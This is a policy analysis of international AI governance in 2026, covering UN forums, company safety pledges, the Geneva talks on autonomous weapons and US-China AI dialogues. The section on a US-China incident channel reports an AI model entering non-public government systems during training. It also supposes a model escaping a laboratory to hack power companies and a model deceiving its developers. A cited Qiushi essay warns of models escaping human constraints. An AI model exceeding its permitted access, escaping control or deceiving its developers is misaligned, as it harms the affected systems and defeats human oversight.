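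The Global Dialogue met for the first time in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All 193 UN members had a seat, including the four authoritarian states, alongside companies, scientists and campaigners. The two chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, had consulted for six months and received more than 1,500 written submissions. The United States sent an adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. The EU's representative warned against a race to the bottom.

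Governments discussed access to AI, safety, human rights and human oversight, but adopted no limits on developing or using AI. The main proposal was a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would connect existing initiatives and help countries use the same technical terms and ways of reporting incidents. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) predicts that the proposal will help smaller countries work together but says it cannot bind the United States or China. Costa Rica suggested having a minimum set of common definitions and reporting methods ready by 2027.

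Common definitions could still be useful later. If governments agreed on what counts as a serious AI incident, a future treaty could require them to report such incidents. But the Dialogue has little time to develop these definitions, because its present mandate ends with its next meeting, in New York in May 2027. The mandate also covers only civilian AI, so delegates cannot use the Dialogue to negotiate over the systems that Russia, Iran and North Korea are putting into drones and missiles.

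China is also building its own forum. At its Shanghai conference in July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which will probably have its headquarters in the city. Chinese officials present it as a place to cooperate on innovation. Members might eventually agree on safety rules there, and Beijing might find rules from a body it leads easier to accept. Beijing would also have more influence over their content.

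Russia now also supports UN work on AI, as long as it stays civilian. In November 2026 it put forward a resolution backing the panel and the Dialogue, co-sponsored by North Korea, Belarus, Burkina Faso and Nicaragua. The newspaper Kommersant reported that the draft excluded military uses and called on states to respect human rights throughout the life of an AI system. The Russian diplomat Dmitry Chumakov presented it as help for countries that wanted a digital future free from the dictates of a few states and corporations.

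A UN committee approved the Russian draft by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, after the United States and the European Union objected, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The full Assembly was due to consider it in December. North Korea could sponsor a text on human rights because the text gave outsiders no way to examine the country's conduct. North Korea had voted against a far milder proposal to discuss military AI in Geneva.

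### What governments did afterwards

It is hard to find a case of any of the four states changing its conduct because of these texts. At The Hague, governments agreed to develop national frameworks for military AI. China had already published a position paper on the subject in December 2021, so it could endorse this point without new work. It declined to endorse the next two military texts. Russia and Iran made no commitments at New Delhi that an outsider could check, and North Korea has made no summit commitments.

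The American record also shows that signing a declaration may do little to constrain later policy. Washington wrote its own political declaration on military AI, which 47 states had endorsed by November 2023, according to Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*. In June 2026 President Trump replaced the previous administration's memorandum on AI in national security and told the Pentagon to update its rules on autonomous weapons within 90 days, Brookings reports. The new rules could keep everything the United States promised in 2023, but the declaration gave other governments no say in whether they do.

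A lack of visible change doesn't prove the texts had no effect. An official in Beijing might have used the Bletchley Declaration to argue for a stricter testing rule, and outsiders would probably never hear of it. The companies' promises are easier to check because they include commitments to publish documents.

### What companies promised in Seoul

The sixteen companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024 promised more than any government did at these summits. Each agreed to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit the following February, setting out what level of risk it considered intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. Four more companies joined later. Three of the twenty signatories are Chinese: Zhipu (now called Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI.

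In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks. All twelve were among the seventeen non-Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments. They included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, as well as Naver from South Korea and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. None of the three Chinese signatories was on the list. The other five signatories missing from it were IBM, Inflection AI, Samsung, the French company Mistral and an Emirati research institute.

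The pledge explains only some of the twelve frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023, and Google DeepMind released its own a few days before the Seoul summit. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs in the weeks before the Paris deadline, and the timing suggests that the pledge influenced them. Its effect on later frameworks is harder to judge, because a California law has required large frontier developers to publish them since January 2026.

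Publishing a framework is also easier than following it. xAI had only a draft by the Paris deadline and didn't finish it until August 2025. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 without the usual safety documentation, which it published weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise.

The Future of Life Institute graded eight companies on a wider range of safety practices in December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Meta, xAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek received a D, and Alibaba a D−. The gap between the best American companies and the others was larger than the gap between Meta and its Chinese competitors. Z.ai had signed the Seoul commitments and DeepSeek had not, yet they received the same grade. This comparison covers too few companies to prove much, but it gives no sign that signing made Z.ai safer. The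 grades also depend heavily on what companies publish, so they may underrate a company that tests its models in private.

### What Chinese companies promised at home

That caveat matters in China, where companies report more to regulators than to the public. Since 2023 they have had to submit public generative AI services for a security assessment if those services could influence public opinion. The assessments deal mostly with content, including political content that the Communist Party forbids, so even thorough testing for them may not show whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

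In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, signed safety commitments through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which has close links to the industry ministry. They promised to set up teams to manage risks, have testers try to make their models misbehave, protect data and infrastructure, and be more open about their models. Much of this resembles the Seoul commitments, but the companies did not promise to stop developing a model if its risks became intolerable.

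The alliance may have more influence over these companies than a foreign summit does, because a company that embarrasses the ministry will still have to deal with it afterward. The alliance also brought in DeepSeek and Alibaba, which had not signed in Seoul and whose open models people use around the world. DeepSeek has published some safety test results, including those that accompanied an article on its R1 model in *Nature* in September 2025. It is unclear whether the pledge, the journal's reviewers or criticism from abroad prompted the company to publish them.

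Outside testing is a stronger check than a company's own report. According to Brookings, the American government's AI testing centre made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, to evaluate models before release. No Chinese developer is known to give foreign evaluators comparable access. At a UN summit in July 2026, a Chinese state research academy that helps run the industry alliance invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods of testing models. If foreign researchers could use that initiative to test unreleased Chinese models, the results would be much better evidence than the companies' promises.

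The demands on companies became lighter at New Delhi. Nolan reports that Indian and global AI companies agreed to publish anonymised statistics on how people use their systems and to test them in more languages. Both could be useful to the public, but a company could keep every promise it made there and still release a dangerous model.

### Why a company's pledge does not bind its government

Zhipu's signature in Seoul did not bind the Chinese government, so foreign governments would have had no grounds to complain to Beijing that the army was breaking the commitments.

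In January 2025 the United States put Zhipu on a trade blacklist, saying the company had helped modernise China's military. Zhipu rejected the accusation. Even if it did help, that would not in itself have broken the Seoul commitments, which do not forbid military customers.

A government can also overrule a company. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support state intelligence work, and a Chinese company would find it hard to refuse the army by citing a pledge it made in South Korea. American companies have more room to refuse, but according to Brookings, Trump's June 2026 memorandum orders agencies to end their contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products.

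An army often does not need the company's cooperation, because Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba release models that anyone can download. Officers could adapt one on their own servers to choose targets, and the developer might never know. The developer would have kept its promises, and any safety framework it had published would not bind the army.

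## How one state can block rules: the talks on autonomous weapons

In the UN talks on autonomous weapons, one state's objection blocks a text for everyone, whereas a government that disliked the A Coruña text could leave it unsigned and the others could still publish it. The UN talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on arms that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. In November 2026, the treaty's members had to decide whether to start negotiating binding rules.

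### The convention and its protocols

The convention is mostly a framework to which its members add protocols. Each protocol is a separate treaty on one type of weapon and binds only the members that join it. The five so far deal with fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, lasers designed to blind, and unexploded munitions left behind after a war. Of the 128 countries in the convention, 111 had joined the laser protocol by May 2026, according to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026).

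Campaigners often cite the laser protocol because governments adopted it in 1995, before any army had used a blinding laser. China, Russia and the United States all joined, and they probably gave up little by doing so, since their soldiers had many other ways to disable an enemy. Autonomous drones are a harder case because armies already use some in Ukraine and expect a great deal from them.

The convention's members decide by consensus, so Russia, China and the United States each have a veto. Iran and North Korea have never joined, so they can attend meetings as observers but cannot block decisions.

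### The talks from 2013 to September 2026

Members agreed in November 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons, and experts first met in 2014. In 2019 governments endorsed eleven guiding principles, including one that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. Many governments hoped that the convention's five-yearly review conference in 2021 would open negotiations on a treaty. Instead, members agreed "merely to continue discussions", Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate ‘killer robots’* (2021) reported. Amnesty International UK's *Geneva* blamed opposition from Russia and the United States in particular.

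In 2023 the members gave their expert group a more specific task. According to the United Nations (2025), it was to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging what kind of instrument this would be. The group's Dutch chair collected these elements in a draft and revised it after each session. In September 2025 Brazil, speaking for 42 countries, said the draft was already good enough to start negotiations. A year later more than 70 countries agreed, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

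Much of the argument was about which weapons the rules should cover. In 2018, China proposed a very narrow definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. Its five features included that no human intervenes at any stage, that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started, and that it learns and expands its own abilities. Few armies would want a weapon they could not switch off. Russia's V2U drone, which Ukrainian intelligence says chooses its own targets, would fall outside this definition if its operators could call it back.

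The expert group, known as the GGE on LAWS, settled on a broader definition. Its *Rolling text* (2025) describes a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. Nihon Jiji Shimbun reports that by September 2026 the group had excluded cases in which the person planning or carrying out an attack chooses the specific target and the timing. The V2U would probably count if it searched an area and picked a vehicle nobody had chosen, but not if it only steered itself towards a tank that an operator had selected.

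The governments also wanted different outcomes:

- **Russia** held that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. Jurist, a legal news service, cites a Russian paper that called for balancing humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.
- **The United States** wanted voluntary rules. Breaking Defense (2023) explained its fear that a treaty would hold back useful military technology in the countries that complied. The State Department said at the time that it was too early to negotiate one.
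- **China** said in 2018 that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, though not on developing them. With its narrow definition, such a ban would have affected few real weapons.
- **Iran** was less outspoken. It abstained, as China did, when the UN General Assembly first voted on autonomous weapons in 2023.

The experts adopted their final report on 4 September 2026, after Russia and the United States had insisted on cuts. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) lists the cuts. The final version no longer mentions the design and development of weapons, so it deals mainly with how armies use them. It covers only the laws of war instead of all international law, which leaves out human rights law and therefore most police use. It also drops references to ethics, predictability and traceability. Traceability would have helped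 investigators reconstruct, for example, why a drone attacked a bus. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), citing the Washington Post, adds that the two governments removed a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI.

Some useful content survived in the final report, which said that armies should keep autonomous weapons within a responsible human chain of command, limit where and for how long they operate, and be able to deactivate them where feasible. Human Rights Watch thought this was enough to begin negotiating a treaty. But the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, noted that the experts had agreed on general principles, not on any specific ban. It wanted to prohibit weapons that target people and weapons whose behavior nobody can predict.

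### The conference of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference opened on Monday 16 November, and Russia immediately blocked its agenda in a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Russia had similarly held up the experts' agenda in March 2022. The conference never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, but delegates kept discussing autonomous weapons.

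Governments considered three proposals. The United States suggested a non-binding text, with a first version by the end of 2029. It argued that governments could apply such a text at once and revise it as technology changed. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol within a year. Most of the governments present supported a compromise between the two, under which members would have negotiated a protocol by 2028.

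Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count halfway through the week. Jurist makes the slightly weaker claim that the same 98 states support or are "open to" a binding instrument. Either way, they far outnumbered the known opponents.

The most detailed account of what happened next is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), by Magnus Løvold of Lex International, a group that campaigns for stronger international law. The table follows the changes Løvold describes.

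| Time | Task under discussion | What supporters of a treaty gave up |
|---|---|---|
| **Early in the week** | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 | Nothing yet |
| **Thursday evening** | "Consider and formulate" appears as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol" | Agreement that the talks would aim at a treaty |
| **Friday afternoon** | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law | A clear task of writing new rules, which delegates would now do only "where appropriate" |
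| **Friday night** | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding parts | The treaty form, though at least some parts would still bind |
| **Saturday, about 2:00** | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Any assurance that some of the text would bind |
| **Saturday, 3:30** | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | Negotiation as the task, and bans or limits as required content |

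Russia reportedly objected to the 2:00 version because of the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". The second phrase closely matches the start of the convention's full title, "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons". Løvold also reports that the head of the Russian delegation said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. Nobody else in the room could check this, and it meant that they could not change his mind.

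Replacing "protocol" with "instrument" was probably the most damaging change. A protocol is a treaty that governments ratify, while an instrument can be a set of guidelines. The word "elaborate" is less of an obstacle than it sounds. In 2019, on Russia's initiative, the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and it produced a treaty. Unlike the autonomous weapons experts, however, that committee knew from the start that it was writing a treaty.

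Requiring decisions "by consensus" lets any member block the draft in the expert group, the group's later report, or the members' final decision to adopt a protocol. The experts had also worked by consensus under the 2023 mandate, so Russia and the United States kept their veto.

The experts' mandate was about to run out, and without a new one the talks would have ended. This put more pressure on the majority than on Russia, which could accept that outcome much more easily than Austria or Brazil could. A consensus rule gives the most bargaining power to whoever needs an agreement least, and nearly all the concessions here came from the governments that wanted a treaty.

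### How far the official text supports the campaigners

Campaigners described the result as a failure. Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) called for taking the issue elsewhere, and the ICRC (2026) regretted that members had not agreed to a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) reports that the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, saw the result as "a significant step forward".

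The adopted document supports part of each view. As Nihon Jiji Shimbun points out, it does not contain the word "negotiate". But the experts must now write the instrument itself, when before they only had to collect elements for one. They must also recommend whether members should adopt it as a binding protocol. The 2028 deadline matches the majority's proposal, and the ten days of meetings a year match the American one. Members will decide later whether the instrument is legally binding.

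Løvold is too harsh in saying that the planned instrument has "no clear content". The experts are to set out which principles of the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and how armies should follow them. They will also consider whether the law needs developing further. An army could learn from such a text even if it prohibited nothing new.

It is harder to confirm who objected to what, because the final document does not name the objectors or give their reasons, and the decisive talks took place behind closed doors. Other reports support the broad outline of Løvold's account. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) listed Russia among the countries stalling on Friday, and Ziegler reproduces a Swiss report that the United States was among those opposing a mandate to negotiate a ban. The evidence for the exact order of the changes comes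 mainly from Løvold, who wanted a treaty and often uses the word "reportedly".

China's role is less clear. Løvold, Jurist and an Associated Press story on KSL, *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, all discuss obstruction by Russia and the United States, but none mentions an objection from China. Three weeks earlier, China had abstained when a General Assembly committee called on the convention's members to move to negotiations. Abstentions don't affect the result of a committee vote in New York, and a government that stays silent in Geneva allows a consensus to form. China may have been willing to accept a protocol, or it may have expected Russia to block one and seen no reason to share the blame.

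Iran is outside the convention, so it could not have blocked the mandate, and it was not among the five countries that voted no in October. It belongs to the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries whose members in the convention called for a binding instrument. But North Korea and Belarus also belong to the movement and voted no, so membership is weak evidence of what Iran itself wants.

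### Authoritarian states or military powers

Regime type is a poor guide to which countries opposed negotiations. In the October vote, 163 countries voted in favour, 5 voted against and 9 abstained. Russia, North Korea and Belarus voted against, as did the United States and Israel, which hold free elections. China, which is authoritarian, abstained. Cuba, a one-party state, has called for a ban since the early years of the talks.

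Military interest is a better explanation. Russia, the United States and Israel all develop advanced autonomous weapons, and the Associated Press writes that Russia and the United States want fewer limits on developing them. Most of the countries that want a treaty have no such programme and would give up little. But this isn't a perfect explanation either, since China has a large programme and didn't vote no.

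The State Department opposed a binding treaty in 2023 under President Biden, and the Trump administration still opposed one in 2026. Even if Russia had been absent in November, the United States would probably have prevented a mandate to negotiate a protocol.

Russia's conduct still differed from Washington's. The United States published its preferred plan and argued for it openly, while Russia took up the conference's time with procedural disputes and, by Løvold's account, rejected even a mandate that left the instrument's legal force undecided. Løvold does not attribute the last round of objections to the Americans. Without Russia, the members might have kept the 2:00 version, which referred to prohibitions and restrictions.

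It is unclear why Russia worked so hard to block a protocol. It would have been bound only if it chose to join, so it could have let other states write one and stayed out. Researchers who emphasise norms plausibly argue that Russia expected a ban to make its weapons look illegitimate even if it never signed. A government that thought such texts had no influence would be unlikely to spend a night arguing over a verb. But Russia may also have wanted to prevent a precedent for other weapons, or simply to frustrate Western governments while it was at war.

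### Writing a treaty without the objectors

Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren't Waiting* describes a growing search for other places to agree on rules, including regional meetings and the General Assembly. Governments have bypassed the convention twice before. In 1996 its members tightened the rules on landmines but did not ban them, so Canada invited willing governments to write a separate ban, which they signed in December 1997. Ten years later Norway did the same for cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. The Dublin Diplomatic Conference's *Final Document of Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008) lists preparatory meetings in Lima, Vienna and Wellington before the final negotiations in Dublin in May 2008. The process took about fifteen months because opponents of a ban could not stop it.

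Both treaties changed their members' behavior. Members of the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines, and members of the cluster munitions treaty have destroyed all the stocks they declared. The treaties also had some effect on countries that did not join. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, announced in 2016 that it would stop making them, partly because sales had become politically difficult.

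None of the four authoritarian states joined either treaty, and Russia has used both cluster munitions and mines in Ukraine. The United States, which also stayed out, gave Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and antipersonnel mines in 2024, so the stigma against these weapons did not deter it for long once it saw a military need. Because of the same selection effect, the treaties mostly constrained governments that were willing to accept limits.

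Some of those governments have since changed their minds. In March 2025, Lithuania became the first country to leave the cluster munitions treaty, and it recently left the landmine treaty too, along with four other countries. All five border Russia, which never joined the landmine treaty. A ban on autonomous weapons could come under the same pressure, especially as drones have become central to Ukraine's defence.

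Leaving such a ban would also be easier than leaving a ban on mines. A country that has destroyed its mines needs factories and time to replace them, while one that gave up autonomous weapons could keep its remotely piloted drones and perhaps make them autonomous with new software. Outsiders could count the mines a government destroyed, but they would struggle to confirm that it had not written that software.

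Supporters of a treaty can take it to the UN General Assembly, where the major powers take part but have no veto. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus at a UN conference on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons. Supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it a few days later by 154 votes to 3. Russia and China abstained, but China joined the treaty in 2020. It is unclear how far membership has changed China's arms exports. Iran, North Korea and Syria have not joined.

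Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons appear to have the votes to do the same. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly asked the convention's members to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiations", and the October 2026 text urged them to begin negotiating.

Japan's position shows why some governments hesitate to support a binding treaty. In 2024 Tokyo called for effective rules instead of legally binding ones, and said all countries with advanced technology needed to take part. Nihon Jiji Shimbun explains Japan's concern that under a treaty without China, Russia, North Korea and the United States, it would accept limits while its neighbours' weapons remained unregulated. Such a treaty might still make autonomous weapons less acceptable over time, but Japan would be at a disadvantage from the day it joined. The experts in Geneva meet again on 1 March 2027, and governments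 that prefer the Assembly do not have to wait for their report.

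## What the United States and China have agreed between themselves

Russia could stall a conference in Geneva, but it cannot veto an agreement between the United States and China. By the UN panel's estimate, those two countries have about 90% of the computing power in the world's largest AI supercomputers, so a limit they both kept would cover most frontier development.

The United States and China have not agreed to limit AI development. Their officials and leaders have discussed AI at several meetings since May 2024, but after each one the two governments issued separate accounts instead of a joint text on AI. Descriptions of what they agreed therefore depend partly on which government's account is used.

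| Meeting | American account | Chinese account | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Geneva, May 2024** | Raised concerns about Chinese misuse of AI | Objected to American technology restrictions | No second round under Biden |
| **Lima, November 2024** | Humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same, in nearly the same words | A year later, neither voted for a UN resolution on the subject |
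| **Washington, September 2026** | A "Super Intelligence" dialogue and an incident channel | An "AI" dialogue and an incident channel | The US Treasury secretary described an agenda that China has not published |
| **Shenzhen, November 2026** | Trump said guardrails were good | Xi said AI must always remain under human control | The Treasury secretary announced an agreement on military decisions |

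### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in California in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI. Their officials met behind closed doors in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House called the talks candid and constructive and said it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. Beijing said it had objected to American restrictions on its AI industry and wanted the UN to lead on global rules. Neither side intended to change what the other had complained about, and they held no second round before Biden left office.

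The two presidents got further in Lima on 16 November 2024. Both governments reported that the leaders had affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons and to develop military AI prudently. Their accounts matched so closely that officials must have negotiated the wording beforehand.

The Lima agreement required nothing new of the United States, which had made the same promise with Britain and France in 2022. An American official, Paul Dean, had publicly urged China and Russia to follow in May 2024. The promise was new for China, but there was no public sign that Beijing had planned to let a computer launch its missiles, so the agreement probably required little change from either country. It also covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons. An AI system could still interpret radar data, conclude that an attack was under way and recommend a response,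 leaving a president a few minutes to accept or reject its advice.

In Lima, China agreed to a statement on human control over nuclear weapons. Two months earlier, it had declined to endorse the Seoul military summit's text, which contained a similar promise. The Seoul text covered much else, so the nuclear promise may not have been the obstacle. When the UN General Assembly voted in December 2025 to demand human control over nuclear command systems, the United States voted no and China abstained. Both governments seem more willing to make this promise to each other than to accept it as a demand from other countries.

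### The dialogue agreed in 2026

The United States and China resumed AI talks under Donald Trump. He and Xi Jinping agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* Officials held the first session in Manhattan on 20 September, four days before Xi was due at the White House. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, proposed that each government tell the other about AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he presented this as a way to communicate, not as anything like a treaty. The American side kept chip export controls out of the talks, although Beijing had wanted to reopen that issue more than any other.

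China's commerce ministry described the Manhattan session as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Vice Premier He Lifeng, who also negotiates tariffs, led the Chinese delegation. Trade officials can speak with authority about exports and companies, but they do not command missiles or drones. The two militaries plan to sign a memorandum on crisis communications through a separate process, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

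The leaders approved the dialogue and the incident channel during Xi's visit. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two official statements one after the other. They match almost word for word, except that the American statement uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", where the Chinese one uses "AI". The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the new term. The difference is small, but it shows how easily one side can announce an agreement that the other does not repeat.

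Neither statement promises any limit on AI. The dialogue exists to "exchange views on risks and benefits", and Trump's trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the summit had produced "no specific new AI developments" (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*).

Bessent gave a fuller agenda in a speech on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment in charge. China's public summary did not mention those subjects. The next exchange was due in November, but by 17 November, the day before the Asia-Pacific summit opened in Shenzhen, neither government had announced a separate date for it. It is unclear whether the leaders' meeting at the summit replaced it.

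### What the incident channel would do

Journalists have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. But a promise to report incidents requires a definition of an incident as well as someone at each end of the line. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) finds that the public statements do not define an incident or specify who would staff the channel and what either government should do after an alert.

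An accident in June 2026 shows why the threshold matters. During an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. It is unclear whether Washington would have to report this to Beijing. Nothing in China was affected, but Chinese officials would surely want to know that an American model had got into a government system during training.

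In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that could lead to a nuclear detonation, and of unidentified objects on their missile warning systems if these might create a risk of nuclear war. An officer on night duty could apply that rule, but the term "serious AI incident" would give the officer much less guidance.

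Staffing matters because Chinese officials have left American calls unanswered in past crises. After a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane in April 2001, the US ambassador could not reach senior Chinese officials for hours. In February 2023 China's defence minister refused to speak to his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Both countries already had ways to call each other, but an official in Beijing may not dare to answer before the leadership has decided what to say.

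The government that receives an alert must then act on it. Suppose a model escapes from an American laboratory and starts hacking Chinese power companies, and Washington tells Beijing that the escape was an accident. Chinese officials would want proof, and details that help them stop the model, such as which servers it is using. American officials might fear that sharing this information would reveal how the model works. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that without shared criteria and an agreed response, one government could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

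Each government's incentive to report an incident would depend on whether the other was likely to find out anyway. In the power company example, Washington would gain by explaining itself quickly, because China would notice the intrusion and might retaliate. If a model deceived its developers inside a laboratory and nobody outside knew, an alert would mostly reveal a weakness to a rival. The channel could therefore work quite well for accidents that cross borders and still carry almost no news of the private failures that safety researchers most want to hear about. It also depends on companies reporting incidents to their own governments.

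Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting by sharing limited, nonsensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could obstruct even this. The two governments could, for instance, agree on a short list of example incidents and test the line with a few false alarms.

### Shenzhen and military decisions

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Bessent told the television channel CNBC that they had reached an important agreement on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) gives his words, which contain at least two different rules:

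- Humans should take part in "any military decisions that SI makes".
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

A rule requiring human involvement in any military decision is much broader than one covering only major operations. Suppose a Chinese general orders an attack on an island, and a thousand drones then choose their own targets. The attack satisfies the narrower rule because a human launched it, but it violates the broader one unless approving the attack as a whole counts as taking part in every choice the drones make.

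The official Chinese account, published by the state news agency Xinhua, contains neither rule (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). According to the account, Xi said the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI's security risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", but it does not mention military decisions. It also says Trump called for cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. Trump himself said only that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good.

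Bessent may have accurately reported an agreement that Beijing preferred not to publish. Chinese summaries of such meetings often leave things out. The idea would not have been hard for Xi to accept, since Li Chijiang had already told the A Coruña summit that weapons should always remain under human control. Or Bessent may have turned a general remark about human control into a specific promise about war. The Lima promise is much better supported, because both governments published it at the time. Until Beijing confirms the Shenzhen agreement, the safest course is to treat it as one American official's description of a conversation.

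Even if the promise were confirmed, a breach would be hard to prove. "Involved" could describe an officer who studies each target for ten minutes or one who presses "approve" two hundred times an hour, and "major" has no agreed meaning. The clearest breach would be a large strike that a computer started with no human order. If China launched one, the United States would see the missiles but not whether a person had ordered the launch, because the evidence would be in Chinese command logs and officers' memories. China would have the same difficulty with an American strike.

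Neither government would gain much from breaking the narrower rule, since commanders generally want to decide for themselves when a war starts. This makes the promise believable, but for the same reason it probably changes little. Bessent said the promise had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview he said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He did not say whether such an attack counts as a major military operation.

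### The three-power declaration

Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen on the same day, and the three published a joint "peace declaration". It is a useful comparison because all the parties agreed on its wording. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the leaders reaffirmed that a nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no date for it. They also supported UN reform, greater fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials in international courts. Putin had an obvious interest in that immunity, because he is wanted by the International Criminal Court.

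The declaration did not mention the wars in Ukraine or Iran, and it contained no plan for talks on a nuclear treaty, although New START had expired nine months earlier. Putin told reporters that its goals were not ambitious and that nobody would be forced to comply, which is true of any political declaration.

In January 2022, Russia and the other four recognised nuclear powers made the same statement about nuclear war. Russia invaded Ukraine the following month and, without literally breaking the promise, used the fear of nuclear war to discourage Western help for Ukraine.

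The advantage of a joint text over the AI understandings is therefore that nobody can dispute what the parties said, but a joint text does not make them do more. The Lima sentence on nuclear weapons appeared only in separate accounts, yet it was more specific about conduct than most of what the three presidents signed together.

### Whether Beijing wants restraint

A self-enforcing agreement requires China to see some gain in holding back. Senior Chinese leaders do talk about losing control of AI. Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI brought unprecedented risks, and called for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that he raised the subject of human control again in Washington in September 2026, while Trump was dismissing fears about AI.

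Party publications have gone further. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, a November 2026 essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Qiushi explains the Party's thinking to its own officials, so the essay is harder to dismiss as a message for foreigners than a speech in Shanghai would be. However, the essay does not order AI laboratories to do anything.

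Legislation would matter more. In November China's economic planning agency promised to speed up AI laws and to set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. The promise of legislation was not new, since the government had put an AI law on its legislative plan in 2023.

China's ministries of commerce and science have made a more concrete proposal, which would put 23 AI technologies under export controls. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that the ministries say they want to prevent AI from escaping control or spreading improperly. The controls could restrain Chinese companies that sell abroad, and they would worry the Russian businesses that rely on those companies' models. But they would not limit what Chinese developers build, and a government that cared only about keeping its best technology from rivals might write the same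 rule.

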